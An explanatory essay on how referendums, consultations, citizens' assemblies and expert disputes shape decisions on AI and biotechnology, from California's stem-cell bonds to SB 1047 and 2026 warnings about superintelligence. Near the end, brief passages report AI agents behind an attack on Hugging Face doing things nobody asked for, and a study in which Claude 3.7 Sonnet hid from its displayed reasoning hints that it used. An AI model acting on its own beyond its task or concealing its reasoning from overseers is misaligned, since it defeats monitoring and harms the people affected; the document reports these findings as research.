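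### Proposition 14

By 2020 CIRM had committed almost all its money, and Klein returned with Proposition 14, which authorised another $5.5 billion in bonds. The state's analysts put the total cost with interest at about $7.8 billion. At least $1.5 billion of the bond money was for diseases of the brain and nervous system, such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

Supporters could now point to a record that included some 90 "FDA-approved clinical trials". The phrase is accurate but easy to misread, because the FDA had approved testing those treatments on people, not the treatments themselves. Opponents answered that President Barack Obama had lifted Bush's restrictions in 2009, and that the state was short of money during the pandemic.

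The measure passed with 51% of the vote, eight points less than in 2004. Disappointment with the results may explain part of the drop, but so could the recession, the higher price or the return of federal funding. A strong opposition campaign was probably not the cause, because opponents had almost no money.

### Uncertain benefits and uncertain harms

In Florida the argument was mostly about harm. Opponents asked for long-term evidence that the insects were safe, which is hard to obtain without releasing them somewhere. The FDA's verbal ratings, such as "extremely low", gave worried residents little help. Its own figures supported a description that would have been easier to judge, "up to 6,000 females, each living two or three days".

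Oxitec's promise was modest enough that researchers could check it within months by comparing traps in treated and untreated streets, and the district could stop the releases if they had no effect.

In California, the argument for the measure was mostly about benefits, and almost the only sign of uncertainty was the word "could". Nobody had yet tested an embryonic stem-cell treatment in people. The company Geron began the first such trial in 2010, received a $25 million loan from CIRM in 2011 and abandoned the trial the same year to save money. The economists gave a range of $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion, but even for the lower figure they assumed that the research would produce treatments that cut the state's health costs. The range would have started much lower if they had allowed for the research failing.

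Proposition 71 also set no target or deadline that voters could use to judge whether the programme had failed. In 2020, supporters could therefore cite the number of clinical trials as evidence that it had worked, while critics could cite the number of approved therapies as evidence that it had not.

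## Public consultations and citizen panels on AI and biotechnology

Most governments that have wanted the public's views on AI have asked for written comments instead of holding a vote. AI developers have paid for surveys and discussion groups. Unlike a ballot, these methods let people give reasons and conditions, but the government or company asking can usually ignore the answers. No such consultation on AI appears to have given participants the power to stop or delay a release. A citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closer to having that power over genetic research in 1976.

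### How a written consultation works

The authority running a consultation writes the questions, which gives it considerable control over the answers. From 23 July to 23 September 2026, for example, Canada's government asked for views on making AI more transparent. Anyone could read its discussion paper and reply, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches public consultation on AI transparency* (2026). Mondaq's *Canada's AI Transparency Consultation* (2026) lists five topics, including how to identify AI-generated content and how to track AI agents. The list does not include whether a dangerous model should be released at all. Respondents could still have raised that issue, but only outside the set questions.

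Companies, trade associations and campaign groups write many of the replies to consultations because they employ people to write them. One reply can also represent a whole industry. SIIA's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024), for example, came from a trade association with roughly 375 member companies.

Officials, or contractors they hire, then sort the replies by question and topic, group identical letters and write a summary. Good officials look for facts and arguments they had missed, so one engineer who points out an error may matter more than ten thousand copies of a form letter.

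An authority's duties to the people who reply to a consultation depend on the country and the type of decision. When an American federal agency makes a binding rule, it has to answer the significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if it doesn't. An agency that is only gathering material for a report has no such duty. English courts expect a public body that consults to do so before it has made up its mind, to explain its proposal, to allow enough time for replies and to consider them conscientiously. Even these strict requirements don't oblige the body to do what most of the replies ask for.

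### Why the number of replies is a poor guide to public opinion

People with strong feelings are more likely to respond to a public consultation. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, 10% strongly oppose a project and 90% mildly favour it. If 5% of the opponents write to the council but only 0.1% of the supporters do, the council gets 500 letters against and 90 in favour. About 85% of the letters are against a project that 90% of the town mildly favours. Collecting ten times as many letters in the same way would give the same 85%.

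Campaign groups can legitimately give their followers a text to send, but the number of letters then mostly reflects the size of the group's mailing list. Fraud is a worse problem. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on the equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Internet providers had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them supporting the repeal, and a single student had generated 7.7 million opposing it under invented names.

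Officials can spot identical letters, but a language model can word each letter differently, which weakens that defence. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials what he had done. Identity checks would stop invented people from commenting, but not real people from asking a chatbot to write their letter. Perhaps that should be allowed, since chatbots also help people who find official questionnaires hard to answer.

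Written submissions to a consultation can misrepresent even which side the majority is on, because people choose whether to respond. Pollsters avoid most of this problem by choosing the respondents themselves. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The range is wide because the questions were worded differently, but all five polls found a majority on the same side.

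### GM Nation?

In 2003 Britain's government had to decide whether farmers could grow GMO crops commercially. It paid for a public debate called GM Nation?, which was officially meant to tell ministers about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views" (quoted in Gaskell, 2004, *Science policy and society*). The New Statesman (2003) put the cost at £500,000 and described a steering group of GMO supporters, opponents and agnostics. In an Open University recording, one of the organisers recalls getting the government to double the original budget. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, calls the exercise "parsimonious" in the same recording and says the government did not want too many people to join in.

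Over about six weeks, people held somewhere between 400 and 700 meetings. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 36,557 people filled in a form, either from a booklet or on the website. Of these, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and only 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances.

The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented the industry, claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms and said it had found clusters of matching answers. McCarthy reported at the time that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. But even without orchestration, people who spend a summer evening at a public meeting about oilseed rape are hardly typical of the public.

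The organisers had expected that objection. The Open University explains that they recruited ten separate discussion groups, leaving out anyone who knew a lot about GMOs or had taken part in the controversy. Each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the debate. Participants started out less certain than the people who filled in the forms, and their worries grew as they learned more. *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (Times Higher Education, 2003) lists this shift among the debate's main conclusions. Ten small groups are weak evidence about the whole country, but they are better evidence than the forms because the organisers asked the same people before and after.

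Researchers evaluating the debate then had the polling company MORI interview 1,363 people in their homes. MORI used quotas so that the sample would mirror the population. Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the results.

| | Forms | MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| How people came to answer | They chose to | Interviewers approached them |
| Number of people | 36,557 | 1,363 |
| Against | 86% not happy to eat GMO food | 36% opposed to GMO food |
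| In favour | 8% happy to eat it | 13% supported it |
| In between | About 6% | 39% neither supported nor opposed it |

The two questions were different, so the gap between 86% and 36% is only a rough measure. The last row is more informative because it shows that the largest group in the population had no firm view, and almost none of the people who filled in a form were in that group.

Still, the forms correctly showed the direction of public opinion. In MORI's sample, opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one, and 85% thought that not enough was known about the long-term effects on health. But the forms did not show people's ambivalence, since 56% of the sample also agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) covers the evaluators' findings. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*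 quotes the evaluators calling the official analysis of the results "methodologically worrying".

Many participants suspected that the government had already decided and that the debate was a "camouflage", according to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003). In March 2004 ministers opposed genetically modified beet and oilseed rape because field trials had found that the weedkillers used with them harmed wildlife. They approved one modified maize, but its developer, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks because of the conditions attached. Ministers treated the three crops differently because of the trials, not the debate, in which the public had not distinguished between them. The debate may still have encouraged ministers to set strict conditions for the maize.

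### The American consultation on open weights

The 2024 consultation on open weights probably came closest to a decision on releasing AI models. President Joe Biden had ordered a report on the subject, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on such matters, prepared it. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) opened the consultation on 26 February, and it closed on 27 March. The agency received 332 comments, from developers such as OpenAI and Meta, trade associations, research groups and individuals.

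In July NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which compared three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while staying ready to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government would collect evidence under this policy, if necessary by forcing developers to accept audits and disclose information.

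NTIA says its analysis of risks and benefits relies on the 332 comments together with existing research. Nobody can trace a change in the report's text to the comments, because the agency had published only a list of questions, not a draft.

NTIA wrote that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future open-weight models, as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). The recommendation therefore depended on someone continuing to monitor those models. Six months later, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report. His administration was free to ignore the advice, and the people who had commented had no way to object.

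### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's consultation produced the Code of Practice, which companies now use as a guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has accepted it as a way of showing compliance with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Under the safety chapter, which directly affects releases, a signatory promises to set its own limit on how much large-scale risk it will accept from its most capable models, and to go ahead only with a model that stays within that limit.

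The Commission's AI Office began with a questionnaire in July 2024. The European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act* invited responses from anyone with "relevant expertise and perspectives", and the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) reports almost 430 submissions. Like the American consultation, this one drew roughly one reply per million inhabitants.

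The drafting had far more participants. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts over 1,000, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil-society groups. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. The AI Office had appointed them, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Model providers also had a separate workshop with the office.

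The drafters published three drafts before releasing the final code on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) had allowed nine months for the work, but it took more than eleven.

In the last round, only working group members and observers of the full assembly could give feedback on the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They had 19 days to respond. Outsiders could read the draft online but could no longer comment.

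The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, meaning one big enough to affect society as a whole. The final code requires every signatory to fully assess only four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. Discrimination moved to a wider set of risks that companies only have to consider, and civil-society groups complained about the change.

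It is hard to establish whose comments, if anyone's, led to this change. The European AI Office's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) promised participants confidentiality, whereas anyone can read the comments from the American consultation online. Someone later used AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, to ask for the survey results and for papers showing what two consultancies had done to support the drafting. Confidentiality may have made companies franker about their own safety problems, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the drafters listened mainly to companies.

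### Government consultations in 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) asked for comments on a draft method for measuring what frontier models can do. CAISSI is the US federal unit that evaluates advanced models and, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, has a role in testing them before deployment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone, such as how much further a novice gets in making a poison with the model than without it. Specialists' comments can improve the method, but better measurement won't settle how much uplift is acceptable.

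The same government worked out its review of unreleased models in private. In June 2026 Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. In August, De Mooy (2026) reported in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the group had published no criteria and that the White House meant to keep the framework secret. While the group worked, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers for two weeks. American officials can evidently delay frontier AI, but the public has had no part in these decisions.

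Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test also helps anyone who wants to cheat on it. De Mooy answers that export rules for encryption have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. A developer could look up whether its product needed a review without learning how the government would conduct it. The public could comment on such thresholds. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, wants any system of AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable, which comments on thresholds alone would not achieve.

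Other governments consulted on related subjects. *Getting it right* (2026), from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, asked about AI training and large data centres. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November that the country lacks, among other things, a power to stop dangerous AI and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the witnesses and written evidence behind this finding. Because this was a parliamentary inquiry, ministers must reply to the report but need not accept it.

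### What AI developers have asked the public

Developers have asked the public more concrete questions than governments have, nearly always about how a model should behave. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI is the best documented case. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, a written list of principles that a company trains its model to follow. Participants used an online tool called Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's suggestions. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups support, so the biggest group cannot simply outvote the rest.

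The researchers turned the popular statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it, then trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution for comparison. The model trained on the public constitution gave less biased answers on a test of social stereotypes, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. This is one experiment, though, and the researchers' choices in merging and rewording the statements may explain some of the improvement. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, the model's constitution included a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this exercise.

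Anthropic's next exercise was much bigger but less representative. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. Like the people who filled in the GM Nation? forms, these users had chosen to answer. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and some outside experts.

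OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them $100,000 each to build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore advised the programme and thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done. A later OpenAI project, collective alignment, led more directly to changes in the company's rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare sample answers from a model, and checked their preferences against the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour. Most of the preferences matched the rules. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone.

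Meta's community forums gave participants the most time to think. In a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries answered a survey, read briefing material, discussed it online in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the survey again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the forum. Meta then held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people. In the 2023 forum, most participants accepted that chatbots could seem human and could draw on past conversations, as long as users knew about it.

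It is doubtful that this influenced Meta much. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that small groups of people still set the rules for AI behind closed doors. Reuters had just revealed internal Meta guidelines that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, a rule that a public panel would probably not have approved. Meta deleted the passage when reporters asked about it.

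In all these exercises the company had already decided to build and sell the product. It asked for help with the details, chose the questions, and decided what to do with the answers. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a panel of a hundred Americans, chosen at random, who would get three months of briefings and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions from those submitted by developers, researchers and the public, and the federal government would buy only models that followed one of them. The panel would therefore have more influence than Meta's forums did, but a developer could still refuse, lose the contracts, and release whatever it liked to everyone else.

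### A global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Eleven days later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argued that agreement among chief executives is not enough, because each laboratory fears that its rivals will carry on, and the United States and China have the same fear about each other. "If we slow down, China wins" is also the American companies' main argument against regulation at home, so the race between laboratories and the race between countries sustain each other.

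Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, involves a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, so one leaves only out of fear that another will leave first.

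A made-up example shows how the fear works. Suppose a safe, shared slowdown is worth 4 to a laboratory, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth 0.

| | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The laboratory races | 3 | 3 |

The laboratory should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that all its rivals will. If it has four rivals whose choices are independent, and it is 90% sure that each will slow down, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The laboratory therefore races, even though every company would be better off if they all slowed down. At 95% confidence in each rival, the chance rises to about 81%, and slowing down becomes the better choice without any coercion or change in payoffs.

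Landemore and Tang want assurance instead of coercion. This requires someone who can verify whether a laboratory is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness that all sides believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verification. But the laboratories engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust their reports, and a rival government has even less. The credible witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

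The argument works only if the players prefer slowing down together to racing. If racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 5 in the table instead of 3, a laboratory would do better by racing whatever the others did, and no witness could change its mind. Trump has dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), and he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's call, which included keeping advanced chips from China, by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Neither government is acting as if it would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. Their views might change after a serious accident, or if evidence of danger became harder to dismiss.

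The assembly's source of authority is also unclear, since no electorate would have given it a mandate. An assembly of 1,000 that mirrored the world's population would have about 170 members from China and about 40 from the United States. American officials could call it biased, and anyone could question whether the Chinese members felt free to contradict their government. A Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lot, met around the 2021 climate summit, but governments had promised nothing in advance and did little with its declaration.

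Members of a citizens' assembly would not be able to inspect a training run themselves. They would have to rely on evaluators, who can enter a laboratory only if the company or its government lets them in. An assembly could make a trustworthy evaluator's findings more widely believed, but it couldn't produce them. It would also have to keep meeting throughout a slowdown to report on it, which could take years. Most citizens' assemblies meet for a limited period, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers on AI and democracy for concentrating on such bodies instead of enduring publics.

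Enforcement matters less in a true stag hunt because nobody wants to defect, but the assembly could not punish anyone who did. In her essay on giving people a say, published a month before the one with Tang, Landemore proposed a global constitution for AI and compared it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments that ignore it lose some reputation. Landemore suggests that countries that refused to take part in the AI constitution might lose access to joint research or chips, though other governments would have to impose those losses. She also concedes that many signatories violate the declaration every day.

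Speed is the other difficulty. The earlier essay proposes three stages. Companies would first use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. National assemblies, referendums where possible and a final global assembly would follow if there was time. Only the first stage is fast, and it depends on the companies that the assembly is supposed to be independent of. Landemore herself cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. Using a model to summarise the world's opinions might therefore shift them towards the model's values.

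An assembly could avoid some of the time pressure by doing its work beforehand. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a forum post from August 2026, suggests that citizens set limits on what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. If this approach were applied to the pace of AI, citizens would decide in advance which results should trigger a pause, and evaluators would report when a model reached them.

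Landemore points to Ireland and France as proof that citizens' assemblies work. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to mirror the population recommended legalising abortion in 2017. The government held a referendum on the constitutional change the next year, and voters approved it. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention "without filter" and then rejected some of them. In both countries a single government had commissioned the assembly and could carry out its advice, whereas a world assembly on AI would have no such government.

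### The Cambridge board on recombinant DNA

The Cambridge board did have government backing, though only from a city council. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different species. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared an epidemic, and prominent scientists publicly disagreed with each other. After two crowded hearings, the council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended the halt. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complied.

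The city then set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. None of its eight members did this kind of research. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) mentions a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor among them. The city manager picked the members, so the board was not strictly a citizens' assembly, and eight people were too few to represent a city of about 100,000. But they spent about a hundred hours on the subject over several months and questioned scientists from both sides.

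In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal safety guidelines plus extra conditions, including health checks for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the work. The council made these recommendations law in February. The board only advised the council, which could have refused, although Observer's account describes the board as deciding the matter.

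GM Nation? cost far more than the Cambridge panel and involved thousands of times as many people, yet ministers got less from it that they could use. The British forms recorded what people already felt about a whole technology. The Cambridge members had one laboratory to consider and enough time to find out which dangers were plausible, and they could recommend conditions, which no yes-or-no vote allows. The halt also helped, because it gave the universities a reason to cooperate and kept the experiments from going ahead during the hearings.

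Observer credits the clear rules with making Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. The rules probably helped, since companies like to know what they will be allowed to do. But Harvard and MIT were already there and might have attracted the industry under almost any rules.

The board had power because Harvard wanted to do the research on its own campus, where the city could regulate it. The people most exposed to an accident were also largely the people the council represented, which would not be true of an AI model offered online.

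## How campaigns use rival experts, and how voters judge them

The eight members of the Cambridge board had about a hundred hours to question scientists. Voters in a referendum mostly hear from experts through advertisements, leaflets and news stories, after a campaign has chosen which expert to quote and which sentence. Few voters can check a prediction about what an AI model will do, so they have to decide which experts to believe.

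### Five ways of using experts

Campaigns often use lists of signatories to show expert support. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, another pioneer of the field. Such a list shows that a view isn't eccentric, but not how many people refused to sign.

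Some of the people campaigns cite may not be experts. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, cites an October 2025 open letter that called for a ban on superintelligence. The three signatories Miotti names are Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Their support shows that the idea appeals across party lines, but none of them is an authority on whether people could control such a system.

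A single prominent defector often gets more attention than a long list of names. People who leave a company have seen it from the inside, and they usually give something up by speaking. But thousands of employees stay, and reporters rarely ask them why. A lone dissenter with a striking result can attract similar coverage, as Séralini did with his rat study.

Campaigns also use the reputations of institutions, as opponents of food labels in California did with the FDA and Stanford. Voters can fairly easily check whether the institution ever took the campaign's position.

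A campaign can also attack an expert's funding. OpenAI did something similar when it asked a state watchdog to look into Alexander Oldham's connections. It is useful to know who pays an expert, but that cannot prove the expert wrong.

Finally, a campaign can tell voters that the experts are divided. This mostly helps the side defending the status quo, because unsure voters tend to leave things as they are. It is also easy to do, since one credible dissenter is enough to make the claim true. The Swiss scientists of 1998 used marches and several Nobel laureates to try to convince voters that experts were united.

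### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047, the frontier safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, never went to a public vote. It is still the best example of experts arguing over a rule for frontier AI, because many of the field's best-known researchers took sides on a specific bill.

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, pay for yearly audits and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from attacks on infrastructure.

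Hinton and Bengio supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in a joint letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image collection ImageNet helped start the modern boom in AI, opposed it in *Fortune*. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it.

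| Who made the claim | Claim | What it was about | Could a voter have checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig | The bill was the bare minimum for effective regulation | How much regulation the risk justified | No, it depends on a forecast and a judgement |
| Li | A compulsory "kill switch" would make people afraid to build on open models | The text, and how developers would react | The text, yes |
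| Li | Universities would suffer | The bill's effects | Partly |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Founders could go to prison | The text | Yes |
| Ng | The law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology | Policy | No, it is a matter of principle |
| LeCun | The vast majority of researchers dismissed existential risk | Expert opinion | Yes |

Claims about the bill's text were the easiest to check, and the opponents' claims were often wrong. When Li wrote her article in August, the bill already limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to delete a model that a student had downloaded. The threat of prison applied only to people who knowingly lied to the state, and Wiener removed it that month.

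Li's forecast was more reasonable than her reading of the clause. No university was spending $100 million on training a model, so the bill would not have regulated universities directly. But they depend on weights that companies publish, and a company like Meta might have published fewer of them if it faced lawsuits over what others did with them, though nobody could tell from the bill's text whether it would.

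Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes no sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose model, because the same customer can use it for a recipe and then for a cyberattack without further engineering. But Ng raises a fair question about where the law should put responsibility, and people can't answer it just by knowing how neural networks work.

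LeCun's claim that the vast majority of his colleagues dismissed the risk was probably wrong. Katja Grace and colleagues had surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the bias would have to be extreme for LeCun's claim to be true. The survey also found that most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, which supporters of the bill mentioned less often.

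Nearly all these people had an interest in the result. Li had just founded a company, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups and sat on Amazon's board, and LeCun worked for Meta. Among the bill's supporters, Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, and had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety. Critics said he would profit from compulsory audits, so he gave up his shares and kept supporting the bill. Hinton and Bengio were harder to accuse of a conflict of interest, because Hinton had left Google in 2023 and Bengio was an academic.

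The companies were divided too. OpenAI opposed the bill and asked for federal rules instead. Anthropic demanded changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading laboratories supported the bill.

Politicians took cues from the experts. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she came out against the bill ten days after the *Fortune* article. In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill ignored where people used a system and left out smaller models that could be just as dangerous. He was partly objecting that the bill did too little, whereas Li and Ng had mostly objected that it did too much. He still chose Li as one of the experts to advise him on what to do next.

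### Warnings about superintelligence in 2026

#### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had spent three years training models, but only the last four months at Anthropic. (NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* gives him three years there.)

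Evan Hubinger, one of the people Coxon's claim was about, confirmed part of it. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. A decade from September 2026 runs to 2036, while Coxon's deadline was about 2030, so Hubinger could agree with Coxon in public and still expect most of the danger to come later. Both men also said that present models could not cause extinction, which a campaign leaflet could easily leave out.

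Coxon's accusation that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic acts responsibly was vaguer. Mint reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he expected it to cut corners as the race got tighter. He could describe his colleagues' fears first-hand, but he could only predict what the companies would do next.

His motives look better than most. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left before then, so he had none. He may still have had shares in OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years, but he would hardly have attacked the company if he wanted to protect their value.

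#### Hinton's year

Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September (date from Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). When asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He also told reporters that forecasts for superintelligence had shrunk from 30 or 50 years to "only a few years", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*.

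Hinton's answer changed meaning as other outlets repeated it. Таралеж's *Нобелов лауреат предупреди*, a Bulgarian report, joined the two remarks, so that his deadline for passing a law seemed to be a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in little more than a year. His actual answer was already hard to test, because a law passed after 18 months might still work, and if nothing terrible happened he could say that the danger had only become harder to reverse.

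His claim that AI now helps to design better AI was better supported, since OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement two months later. Hinton called the attack on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl", as reported in Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. The attack is good evidence that agents can do serious things nobody asked them to do, but much weaker evidence that they will soon be beyond anyone's control.

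#### The case for a ban, and a rebuttal

Hinton wants AI development to slow down, but Miotti thinks slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. Miotti wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and then stop anyone else from building it, through agreements backed by deterrence and Western control over advanced chips. Other AI development could continue. He says more than 70 British parliamentarians called for a ban within three days of Coxon's post.

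Part of Miotti's argument rests on his definition of superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that can outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". If a system is uncontrollable by definition, building it is obviously a bad idea. Experts disagree about whether systems much cleverer than people would have to be uncontrollable, and how soon anyone could build them. A ballot question that used his definition would get a large majority, but nobody could tell from it which models it banned.

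An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, responded to an article in which Miotti called for an international treaty. Its writer, a computing veteran, argued that intelligence is a collection of skills, so it makes little sense to say that a machine has more of it than people do. He said that programs have long written other programs, and that every process of improvement eventually levels off. He attributed the idea that machines will form their own goals and exterminate people to science fiction, and added that an AI that could design a virus could also help design the vaccine.

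The first two objections are weak. A system that can break into power stations is dangerous whether or not anyone can measure its intelligence, and improvement could level off far above human ability. The essay also claims that users can follow a chatbot's deliberations by clicking on its displayed "thinking". But when Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the times it used them. The vaccine point is stronger, although Miotti could reply that vaccine research doesn't need superintelligence.

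Yet the same essay calls it a priority to develop the expertise to "monitor, test, and approve" the more powerful systems. Its writer might well vote for a rule requiring independent assessment before release, and so might many people who fear extinction. Experts who disagree about the probability of disaster can still agree on a particular ballot measure, and a campaign that presents them as opponents can hide that agreement.

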